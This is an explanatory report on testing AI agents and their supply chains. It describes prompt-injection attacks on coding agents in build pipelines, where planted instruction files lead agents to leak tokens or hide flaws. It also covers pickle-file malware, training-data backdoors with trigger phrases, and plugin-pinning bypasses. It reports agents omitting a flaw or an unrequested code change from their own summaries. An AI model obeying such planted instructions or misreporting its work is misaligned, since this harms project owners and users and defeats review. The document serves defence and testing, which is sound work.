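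Running many tests at once makes a false alarm more likely. If the gate checks 50 forbidden outcomes separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless version sets off at least one alarm 92% of the time. Bhardwaj uses a standard correction that requires stronger evidence from each test. With 50 tests, the most suspicious result counts only if it would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. At that standard, detecting a rise from 2% to 5% takes about 1,150 attempts per version. A small firm may do better to test only the five outcomes that would hurt it most.

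### What the numbers assume

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, that they come from the same mix of attacks, that the version stays the same, and that the judge is right. The first assumption fails easily. Suppose the 300 clean attempts consisted of 30 different emails, each sent ten times. If every email either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Repeats of real emails add some information, but developers learn more from 300 different emails than from 30 sent ten times each.

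The provider can also unintentionally distort a test. Some providers store and reuse their answers to identical inputs, which makes a model look more consistent than it is, and a provider may update the model during a test. Bhardwaj suggests varying the random settings, shuffling the order of the runs, and finishing a test within the usual time between updates.

The upper bound of 1% applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test, and an attacker can use others. The rule of three would have given GPT-5 Mini a low upper bound for the fixed attack in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, but not for their adaptive search. Sending the fixed attack another 10,000 times would have lowered the bound further without making the agent any safer.

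Stored attacks also become less informative as developers adjust the assistant to resist them. The developer who warned the assistant about earlier approvals made the stored email fail, but a supplier might still succeed by writing that head office has settled the matter. If developers keep adjusting the instructions until every stored attack fails, they may overfit the assistant, so that it resists those emails and little else.

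The remedy is to keep adding attacks that the developers haven't seen. The nightly run can include new variants and a new search for attacks, and someone outside the team can hold back part of the collection. The team can then measure overfitting by comparing results on stored and new attacks. If none of 300 stored attacks works but 12 of 300 new ones do, the repair has mostly fixed the stored examples. The team then adds the new attacks to the collection and uses others for the next comparison, because a held-back set loses its value once developers have seen the results and adjusted to them.

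Programs that write variants tend to repeat themselves, so human testers are still useful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters against jailbreaks, draws on deployment experience to warn that relying only on artificial test sets can lead to overfitting and that regular attacks by people remain essential. It reports that human testers worked much more efficiently when they received sample questions and the scoring rules, and that faults in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks however good the filters were. A gate should therefore use the same configuration as the live product, in case one of the live settings switches off the refund assistant's filter.

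### Three published designs

Most of the available evidence on complete gates comes from proposals and small trials. The most detailed trial is by Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*. The system was a marketing assistant made of eight cooperating agents, which its developers were using internally before its first launch. Each time someone merged a change into the main version of the code, a program sent the assistant a set of test questions and measured five things:

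- the share of tasks completed without a fault (at least 80%)
- the share of longer research conversations in which the assistant kept track of the context (at least 90%)
- the response time that 95% of answers stayed within (under 15 seconds)
- the share of safety tests passed, including prompt injections (at least 95%)
- the share of answers with a source, where the question called for one (at least 80%)

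A version that met all five targets could go ahead. The gate rejected any version that scored below 70% of any target, and a person decided on the rest. The developers turned failures into new questions, and the largest set grew from 59 questions to 133.

Over four weeks and about 20 releases, the gate ran 38 times. It approved 36 versions and rejected the first two, in both cases because only half of the answers that needed a source had one. Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed. Both rejected versions would have passed without the check on sources, while removing the safety check would not have changed any decision.

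The safety results are less informative than they look. At least one safety test failed in 36 of the 38 runs, but the score never fell below the 95% target. Versions tested on the same number of questions always received the same score. For example, all nine runs with 86 questions scored 97%, and all eight with 106 scored 96%. Either no release affected the assistant's resistance to these attacks, or the tests were too coarse to detect a change. An average score can also hide a serious failure among minor ones. If the refund assistant failed 3% of its safety tests, the firm would want to know whether the failures were rude replies or improper payments.

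Maiorano also asked two people to judge 60 answers without knowing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of the answers but with the gate on only 67% and 63%, partly because the gate had rejected 16 answers for being too slow, which readers can't tell from the text. A language model acting as a judge rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features. Maiorano concludes that the two kinds of check complement each other. But the gate did let through bad answers, and because the system had no outside customers yet, the trial couldn't measure how those answers would have affected them.

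Zhou's framework is broader but has less evidence behind it. It is meant for software in regulated fields such as health care, and sorts the risks of language models into six groups: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. Each group has its own tests, which Zhou assigns to the filters, to the software that builds prompts and retrieves documents, or to the product as a whole, so that a team knows where to look when a test fails. Zhou uses the example of an assistant they worked on, which answers questions about a clinical research platform, but does not report how many faults the tests found. The framework sets no thresholds, and nobody has yet compared results across organisations.

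*Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the repair of classifiers rather than the decision to release them. The running system compares the model's accuracy on incoming data with its accuracy before release. If accuracy falls by more than 5%, Kubeflow, an open-source platform for training and running models, starts adversarial training of the existing model.

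In a test on handwritten digits, the strongest attack tried reduced the model's accuracy to 33%. After retraining on images altered by the same amount, the model was 83% accurate when the attacker knew the new model and 89% when the attacker had only the old one. Accuracy on clean images stayed near 99%. Retraining worked less well when it used smaller alterations than the attacker did, so the defender has to guess how much the attacker will alter the images. The attack was the simple one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, and a model that resists it may still be fooled by an attack that searches longer.

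The design would be hard to copy in a real business, because measuring accuracy on incoming data requires knowing the right answers. If the firm with the refund assistant used it to protect a classifier that checks photographs of damaged pallets, the firm would learn which claims were false only weeks later, if at all. It could instead use the same components earlier, as a release gate, by attacking each new version of the classifier with photographs whose right answers it knows and blocking any version whose accuracy under attack is too low.

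None of the three designs has evidence from a product that faced real attackers. Only Maiorano's gate was used to make decisions about actual versions of a product.

### What a gate costs the developers

The price of a test depends mostly on how much work the agent does in each run. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so a check that runs 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But Bhardwaj's own experiments, which used short tasks, cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. At these prices, 585 attempts on the refund assistant could cost from $18 to almost $9,000. Bhardwaj also describes analysing recordings of earlier runs instead of making new ones. Recordings can reveal faults the developers overlooked, but they can't show how the assistant will respond to a malicious email under new instructions.

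The time tests take can matter more than the money they cost. In Maiorano's trial, a typical check took just under seven minutes, and each additional test added about six seconds. At that speed, 585 attempts take almost an hour. A search for 20 forbidden outcomes with 800 attempts each takes 27 hours if the attempts run one after another, so it can't finish overnight. The firm can run attempts in parallel, up to the number of requests its model provider accepts. The delay is the main reason to keep the check at each commit small and leave the search for the night.

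False alarms are harder to fix with money. Suppose the team makes 200 changes a month, one of which makes the assistant easier to attack. The gate flags 5% of the harmless changes and has an 80% chance of catching the harmful one. The team will see about ten false alarms a month and, in most months, one real alarm. Because more than nine alarms in ten are false, a developer who overrides all of them will usually be right, but will sooner or later release a version that is easier to attack. Developers already deal with tests that fail at random in ordinary software, and Bhardwaj cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large projects to such tests.

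The team can reduce false alarms by having the pipeline repeat a failed test with new attempts before it blocks anything. If both tests must fail to trigger a block, the ten false alarms fall to one every two months. The chance of catching the real fault also falls, from 80% to 64%, unless the second test is larger. A larger second test is practical because it runs only after a first failure. A message that shows the developer the malicious email and the resulting payment is also much harder to dismiss than a score of 94%.

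Some overrides are reasonable, for instance when the new version fixes a worse fault than the one the test found. Zhou advises organisations to decide in advance which results block a release and which only require a review, and to have different people build a feature and judge its tests. For the refund assistant, the firm could require a written reason and a second person's signature for each override, and let the override expire after a week. Until it expires, the assistant could keep asking a clerk about every claim.

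## Testing agents where they run: the case of build pipelines

A release gate runs in a build pipeline, and many pipelines now also contain agents. Suppose the firm publishes a connector, a small open-source program that suppliers install to send their orders to the refund assistant. Suppliers' developers suggest improvements to it, and the firm has a coding agent review each one. This agent is an AI system in production, like the refund assistant, but it works among the developers' tools. Anyone who deceives it may be able to change software that every supplier installs.

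Open-source projects often accept changes through GitHub, a site that hosts code. An outsider copies the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which asks the owners to merge the edits. The owners can keep workflow files in the project that tell GitHub what to run when someone opens a pull request. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code agent, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 to Google's Gemini. The counts don't show how many of these projects let an outsider's contribution start the agent.

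### How a reviewing agent gets its keys

When a stranger opens a pull request for the connector, a fully automatic workflow goes through five steps:

1. **Trigger.** GitHub starts a temporary computer, called a runner.
2. **Checkout.** The runner downloads the project with the stranger's changes merged in. It uses an access token for the repository, the project's store of files, and by default leaves that token on its disk.
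3. **Launch.** The workflow starts the agent and gives it a key for the model provider and a set of permitted commands.
4. **Reading.** The agent loads the project's instruction file, and then reads the pull request's description and the changed code.
5. **Reply.** The agent posts its review as a public comment.

The agent therefore has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

An instruction file is a plain text file that tells coding agents about a project's conventions, such as how to run the tests. Claude Code looks for one named CLAUDE.md, Codex for AGENTS.md and Gemini for GEMINI.md. An agent treats the pull request's description as material to review but the instruction file, which the project's owners write, as orders from its operator. Anthropic's workflow tells the model to "always read and follow" the file. Agents treat the file this way because owners need some way to give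 them binding instructions.

The checkout step undermines this arrangement. If the stranger's changes include a new CLAUDE.md, the runner puts it in the project folder, and the agent loads it before reading anything else. The model then cannot tell the stranger's instructions from the owner's.

### Real attacks in disposable repositories

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, an open-source tool that tests such attacks on GitHub itself. For each run it creates a new repository with a real workflow, opens a malicious pull request or issue (a bug report or request that anyone can file), waits for GitHub to run the agent, records the result and deletes the repository. Where possible, a program decides whether the attack worked, for example by looking for a stolen token in a comment. A language model judged whether an attack had distorted a review, and the researchers checked each verdict themselves.

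The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes a coding assistant. Not every attack suits every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, and the attack succeeded in 15. Each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity.

| What the attacker wanted | Combinations tried | Succeeded |
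|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Distort a review | 6 | 5 |
| Find private information | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

In one attack on a code review, the pull request added code to protect web forms. The code had a deliberate flaw that could let an attacker work out a secret value from the program's response times. The pull request also added an instruction file stating that a separate security team reviewed this kind of code. Claude followed the file and didn't report the flaw, but found the flaw when the researchers left the file out. Monitoring for suspicious commands would not detect this attack, because the only sign of it is a warning missing from the review.

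The only successful search for private information used an issue to make Cline's agent list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. An attacker can also run up the owner's bill by sending a description of the maximum length that asks for a very long answer. One such pull request cost the owner $1.11 when the model complied. It still cost $0.32 when the model refused, because the owner pays for the text the model reads.

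Whether thefts and distorted reviews succeeded often depended on where the attacker put the instruction. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, excluding the billing attack and two tests on Cline's agent.

| Model | Text of a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
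| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Providers have evidently trained their models not to follow instructions in pull requests, but this training doesn't help when the same instructions appear in a file that the model has been told to follow. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did resist both instruction-file attacks, so the model matters as well as the workflow. GPT-5.4 resisted every attack the researchers tried on it, though they didn't try the billing attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed the instructions in both files. The researchers didn't test any models as recent as Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

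The researchers ran each test five times, and on GitHub the five results always agreed. But five failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. Rewording the attacks made no difference. All ten new versions of each instruction-file attack worked on Sonnet 4.5, and all ten new versions of each pull request attack failed. For Gemini, the researchers replaced the default trigger with one that gives outsiders' pull requests access to the project's secrets. The Gemini results therefore apply to projects that have chosen this option, which Google documents with a security warning.

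Two of the attacks on Claude Code also worked through an instruction file on GitLab, a rival of GitHub, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. On Hugging Face, the agent also revealed its token in response to the pull request's description, which it never did on GitHub or GitLab. An attempt to distort a review through the description also worked there, but in only one of five runs. An agent's vulnerability to an attack can therefore depend on the platform where it runs.

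### What simulators missed

Many tests of agents replace the real tools with simulated ones, which return prepared text instead of executing the agent's commands. These tests are harmless and need few resources, but the simulated tools may behave differently from those on a real runner.

Isbarov and colleagues compared results from three simulators with live runs for 69 attack channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task for the agent. The simulators were InjecAgent, ToolEmu and AgentDojo, the simulated office from the tests of twelve defences. In the live runs, 14 of the channels worked and 55 failed.

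| Simulator | Real successes it missed | Real failures it counted as successes | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The simulators missed working attacks because they had no real runner. In one attack, the model followed an instruction to read the file where the checkout step had left the token. The simulated runner had no such file and returned nothing, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. On GitHub, the same command returned a working token. False successes occur when a simulator lacks the barriers of a real sandbox, which may hide a credential from the agent's commands or block connections to outside servers. The simulator then records a theft that could not have happened on the real runner.

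InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched real outcomes more often than AgentDojo, even though they detected none of the successful attacks. A program that called every attack harmless would also score 79.7%, because 55 of the 69 attacks failed. A developer who chose a simulator by overall accuracy would therefore choose one that is useless for detecting successful attacks here.

Isbarov and colleagues stress that these benchmarks were not designed to imitate a build pipeline, and that a simulator with a realistic runner would do better. The choice of attacks also affects the result, because the 69 channels come from only ten attack tasks, and six of those depend on files, credentials or settings that exist only on a real runner. The 71.4% figure therefore shows how badly a simulator can do in a setting it wasn't built for, but is weak evidence of its accuracy on an office assistant's email.

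Even a live test can mislead if it runs from the wrong account. A language model suggested hiding commands in a failed test's error message, where another agent would read them while repairing the fault. The attack worked in all five runs from the owner's account, and the agent moved an official release label to unreviewed code. The workflow never started from an outsider's account, because it requires a piece of information that GitHub leaves out when the change comes from a copy of the project. The researchers dropped the attack from their results.

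Each live run takes one to two minutes. For attacks written into a pull request or issue, GitInject can also rebuild the agent's prompt on the developer's computer and test a new wording in under five seconds. A developer can search for attacks this way and then confirm the promising ones on GitHub.

### What protection costs

The researchers then repeated the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, along with five ordinary review tasks, under different protections.

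| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the repository token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's commands | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Delete Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| The token, command and Markdown measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
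| Review only trusted authors' changes | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Those three measures plus the author rule | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

One line in the workflow file (`persist-credentials: false`) keeps the token off the disk, and it had no drawbacks in these tests. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses the standard checkout step, with or without an agent. The setting doesn't protect the model provider's key, which one attack on the Gemini workflow also stole.

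Restricting commands stops the thefts but not the distorted reviews, since an agent can overlook a flaw without running any commands. Deleting Markdown files stops every instruction-file attack in the test, because the instruction files are in that format. But it also hides documentation changes from the reviewer, and agents are starting to load instructions from other kinds of file. The Gemini agent, for example, accepts custom commands in a different format, which the researchers did not test. The researchers suggest keeping all agent configuration out of untrusted contributions, but each new version of an agent may add another file to exclude.

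The author rule stops all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, whom it bars from using the agent. The connector exists to attract contributions from suppliers, so barring them would lose the firm much of the agent's value. The rule also doesn't protect against a malicious instruction file that someone merged earlier.

An agent that can only advise can't merge a bad change. The attacks still achieved their original goals, though, and a developer who trusts the distorted review may merge the change.

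GitHub can also hold a workflow until one of the owners approves it. Once it is approved, the agent is as exposed as before, so the owner has to spot any attack first, which is difficult. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes an experiment in which 15 people looked for anything unusual in projects' README files, the introductions that explain how to install the software. None identified the malicious instructions, while agents that followed the same sort of file leaked data in up to 85% of cases.

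### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have started to use instruction files to attack coding agents. In October 2026 Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, reported that it had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. The file targeted Codex and looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines. Nobody knew how it got there, but a website can save a file to that folder without the user clicking anything. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that check.

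The rest of the evidence comes from the company's own experiments. Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts, though most attempts used a harmless program in place of the malicious one. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file that redirected the agent's traffic to their server and exposed the user's login token. This attack worked about half the time. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer independently checked one part and confirmed that a demonstration page saved a harmless file to the folder.

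Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. Forever sells monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Codex already ignores instruction files in untrusted folders, and OpenAI could presumably make it treat Downloads as untrusted even after the user has worked there. Forever's advice to developers is still sound. It recommends against starting agents in the Downloads folder, and it advises developers to read any instruction file they didn't write and to leave sandboxes and approval prompts switched on.

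An attack on Cline in February 2026 reached many more people. According to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026), someone used a stolen publishing token to release a version of Cline's tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. The harm was small because OpenClaw isn't malicious, but the attacker could have included something worse.

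The security researcher Adnan Khan had found that an outsider could put instructions in an issue's title to hijack the agent that sorted Cline's incoming issues, then steal the project's publishing credentials. When The Hacker News reported the case, nobody had identified the attacker. Khan's method plausibly explains the theft, but the report doesn't establish that the attacker used it.

These cases don't show how common such attacks are. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but passes to agents. It found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 24 targeted an agent that the project itself ran, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the workflow first. One hidden message targeted the agent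 that checks for duplicate issues in Google's Gemini project and told it to copy out the repository's token.

Nakibly and Babo, who work at the security company Radware, replayed the attacks offline against five models. The attacks succeeded against one small, fast model in 19% of cases, and never succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. The census leaves out visible instructions and planted instruction files, so it undercounts total attacks. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories of six well-known technology organisations. Attackers concentrate on prominent targets, so the connector's owners probably face a lower risk for now.

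Removing hidden comments would break some legitimate projects. Two-thirds of the hidden messages to agents came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example by recording which agent had claimed a task. Anyone who can comment can forge such a message, and in ten projects the researchers found hidden messages that recorded an approval or a skipped check.

### Demonstrations that need no instruction file

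Researchers have also demonstrated attacks that would still work under a ban on outsiders' instruction files, though these demonstrations are not evidence of criminal use. In one demonstration, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, asked Claude Code and Codex to test an open-source library for security flaws. The library's README recommended running a checking script, and when the agents ran it, the script started the attacker's program. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) reports that the same text worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attack requires an optional mode in which the agent approves its own commands.

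Mozilla's researchers went further and kept the harmful command out of the project. As Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) explains, the agent follows ordinary setup steps, hits an expected error and runs a suggested fix, which fetches the command from the internet. A scan of the project's files finds nothing because the command isn't there yet.

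An attacker's text can also reach an agent through its other tools. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes fake error reports sent to Sentry, a service that collects reports of software crashes. Tenet Security, which sells protection for agents, says that agents asked to fix the errors followed the attacker's advice in 85% of tests.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious code package that writes an AGENTS.md file while Codex is preparing a project. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk of installing a malicious package in the first place. The attacker can already run code at that point, but the instruction file also gives them influence over Codex, which in NVIDIA's test altered the developer's own program and left the change out of its summary.

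### What to check before the agent runs

A program can find many of these weaknesses by reading the workflow file, without running an agent. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a checker that uses taint analysis, which marks all text that a stranger can write and traces it through the workflow.

One example is the workflow that labelled new issues in OpenAI's Codex project. An issue's title and body went straight into the agent's prompt, and one setting let any GitHub user start the agent. The agent's answer then went to a script that changed the labels. The checker flags a workflow if a stranger's text reaches an agent that can act, or if an agent's answer controls a later script, unless an effective safeguard prevents this. It accepts a rule that admits only the project's members as effective,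 but not a list of permitted users that includes everyone or a prompt that tells the model to ignore injected instructions.

Across 13,392 workflows, the checker raised 519 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 496 (95.6%) as exploitable under their threat model. They reported 187 previously unknown cases to the owners, who sent 26 replies and accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. The 95.6% measures how often an alarm was right and doesn't show how many weak workflows the checker missed. An alarm means only that a stranger can reach the agent, and a well-trained model may still refuse the stranger's instructions.

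Searching for the attacks themselves produces far more false alarms than checking a workflow's settings, which are few and under the owner's control. In Nakibly and Babo's census, a language model labelled 1,019 hidden messages as attacks, and human reviewers confirmed 32 of them. Attacks are so rare that most of what even a good detector flags will be harmless.

For the connector, the pipeline could check the following whenever someone edits the workflow:

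- whether someone without rights to the project can start the agent
- whether outside text enters its prompt
- whether the checkout step leaves a token on disk
- which commands the agent may run
- whether a later script acts on the agent's answer without checking it
- whether the agent loads instruction files from the contribution under review

The firm needs live tests for behavior that depends on the runner, the agent's software and the model together. It can plant a fake credential and see whether an attack extracts it. It can also submit code with a known flaw twice, with and without a malicious instruction file, and compare the agent's reviews. The firm should run both tests from an account with no rights to the project and repeat them after each update to the agent, since an update may change which files the agent trusts.

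Isbarov and colleagues published their attack scenarios after giving the providers time to respond, so the firm can start with those. Running nine attacks five times each would take 45 to 90 minutes in sequence, which fits into a nightly test. Five runs are enough to expose an attack that nearly always works. To show that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, a developer needs about 60 failed attempts in a row, by the rule of three, which would take one to two hours per attack.

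## Checking models, data and plugins before they are used

The tests so far attack a running system. A team can also install a fault along with a model, data set or plugin that somebody else made, and no single check finds every fault of this kind. Suppose the firm with the refund assistant downloads a free image classifier to check photographs of damaged pallets, trains the assistant's language model on past claims, and lets its developers add plugins to their coding agents. The classifier's file could run an attacker's program when a server opens it. The language model could learn to approve any claim that contains a certain phrase. A plugin could be harmless when a colleague reviews it and steal passwords a month later.

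### Model files that run programs

Many models come as pickle files, a format the programming language Python uses to store objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and an instruction can call almost any function on the computer. Opening the file therefore runs a small program with the same access to files and passwords as the software that loads it. Developers nonetheless tend to treat model files as data, because a model consists mostly of numbers.

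A scanner for model files reads these instructions without running them. It checks the functions they call against a list of dangerous ones, such as those that start other programs. An attacker can get past it with a function that does the same job but isn't on the list, or with a file that the scanner and Python read differently. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. Their pickle files were broken just after the malicious instructions. Python runs instructions in order, so it ran the attacker's code before it reached the broken part.

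Developers can avoid the problem with a format that can't store instructions. A safetensors file, for example, starts with a list giving the name, dimensions and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The firm could have its build pipeline reject pickle files, which is simpler than judging whether each one is safe. Some models also come with separate Python code that the loading software runs if the developer allows it, so the pipeline has to check for that too. A safe format doesn't restrict how the model behaves once it is loaded.

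### Faults in the numbers

An attacker who can add text to a model's training data may be able to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how much text this takes. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a fixed trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise, so they measured how random its output was with and without the phrase.

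The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken more than 5,000 documents. It took about 250, or roughly one token in 600,000. Developers therefore can't rely on the amount of training data to dilute an attack.

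The study doesn't show that 250 documents would corrupt a leading commercial model. Those models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and teaching a model to produce gibberish is simpler than teaching it to approve false claims. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. But the researchers saw a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model), and the firm fine-tunes its model on past claims.

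A file scanner can't find such a backdoor, because the poisoned file has the same format as a clean one and contains no instructions. Ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. If the trigger is any three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are a million billion possible triggers, and a program that tried a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all. A search that uses the model's parameters can do better than guessing, but the tester still has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

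The firm has a better chance of finding the fault in the training data, because a program can search text. Suppose a supplier files dozens of small, genuine claims that all contain the same odd phrase, and the clerks approve them. Before training, the firm can search for phrases that occur in approved claims from one supplier and nowhere else. It can also limit how many claims any one supplier contributes. It can't do either for the model it started from if that model's developer has not published the training data.

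### What signatures and inventories show

A digital signature lets the firm check that a model is the one its maker released. The process has three steps:

1. **Hash.** The maker computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. **Sign.** The maker signs the list of hashes with a private key.
3. **Verify.** Whenever a server loads the model, it computes the hashes again, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the maker's public key.

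The list should cover the numbers, the settings and any code that comes with the model. The timing of the third step also matters, because if the firm verifies the model only at download, someone who later breaks into the server can replace the file without being detected by the check.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. A developer who has unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents will sign the poisoned model, and anyone who steals the developer's private key can sign whatever they like.

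A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. Software teams already keep these lists for code packages, and newer versions of the format also record the origin, version and hash of models and data sets. When someone announces that a data set contained poisoned text, a firm with an up-to-date list can find out within minutes which of its products depend on that data set. The list doesn't detect problems itself, and it is only as complete as what suppliers disclose. A firm that rents its model may have little to enter besides a name and a version number.

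Even a complete inventory won't reveal a flaw that nobody has registered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* describes a fault in OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent. On Windows, a malicious tool server could run code on a developer's computer while the agent was logging in to the server. The company behind OpenCode considered malicious servers outside its threat model, and it fixed the fault in September 2026 without publishing a warning or requesting a CVE number. A program that compared a firm's inventory with the public database would therefore not have flagged it.

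### Plugins that change after review

Coding and office agents can load skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a particular task. A skill usually runs with all the permissions of the person who installed it. Registries let anyone publish skills, much as app stores do, and some scan them automatically.

AIR, a security company, tested how well those scans work. It wrote a skill described as a web page builder, got it into a popular collection and advertised it on Instagram. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, all the scanners AIR tried marked the skill as safe, and it reached about 26,000 agents. The skill collected only the user's email address, but AIR says a real attacker could have read files or moved data. The Hacker News (2026) advises teams to check what a skill links to as well as what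 it contains, because the linked page can change after the scan. It also warns that the 26,000 figure comes only from AIR, which was about to launch its own marketplace for vetted skills.

Criminals use the same delay. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that attackers copied real skills to a public registry under nearly identical names, then waited for downloads to build up before making the copies malicious. One group of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations, though that figure counts downloads, not people.

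The Hacker News' *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Uses Ethereum to Keep Its Command Server Alive* (2025) describes a code editor extension that was harmless when it appeared on 31 October 2025. An update the next day let an attacker control the user's computer. By then the extension showed 14,000 downloads, a number the attacker had probably inflated to make it look trustworthy. The extension was on the Open VSX registry. The registry's operator, the Eclipse Foundation, had announced automatic scans of extensions at publication in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). Such scans can catch a malicious update if the registry repeats them for every version, but they can't catch code that an extension fetches later.

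Estimates of how many skills are malicious depend on what is counted. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises two studies. One confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000, or about one in 600. The other found a critical problem in 13.4% of the skills it examined, but that figure includes careless mistakes such as exposed passwords. A firm that blocked every skill with a critical problem would therefore block many whose authors meant no harm, though it might still want to, because criminals can exploit careless mistakes.

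### How Plugin4Shell got around pinning

Pinning is the usual protection against plugins that change. Someone reviews one version, and the agent then installs only that version. In September 2026 AIR published Plugin4Shell, a flaw that defeated pinning in four major coding agents.

Plugin marketplaces usually rely on git, the most common version-control program. Git gives every saved version of a project, called a commit, an identifier of 40 characters computed from its contents. A marketplace pins a plugin by recording the identifier of the reviewed commit. Git also has branches, which are names that a project's owner can attach to any commit and move at will. The attack exploits the possibility of confusing the two:

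1. The marketplace reviews a harmless version of the plugin and records its identifier.
2. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch with that identifier as its name, puts different code in it and makes it the default.
3. The agent downloads the repository and asks git for the identifier. Git finds a branch with that name and supplies the attacker's code.
4. The agent sees that git reported no error and installs the plugin as the reviewed version.

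Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot all worked this way. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, fetched the right commit but referred to it by a shorthand that an attacker could also make ambiguous. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, none of the four agents checked which commit was actually in the folder after step 3. Comparing that commit's identifier with the pinned one would have exposed the swap.

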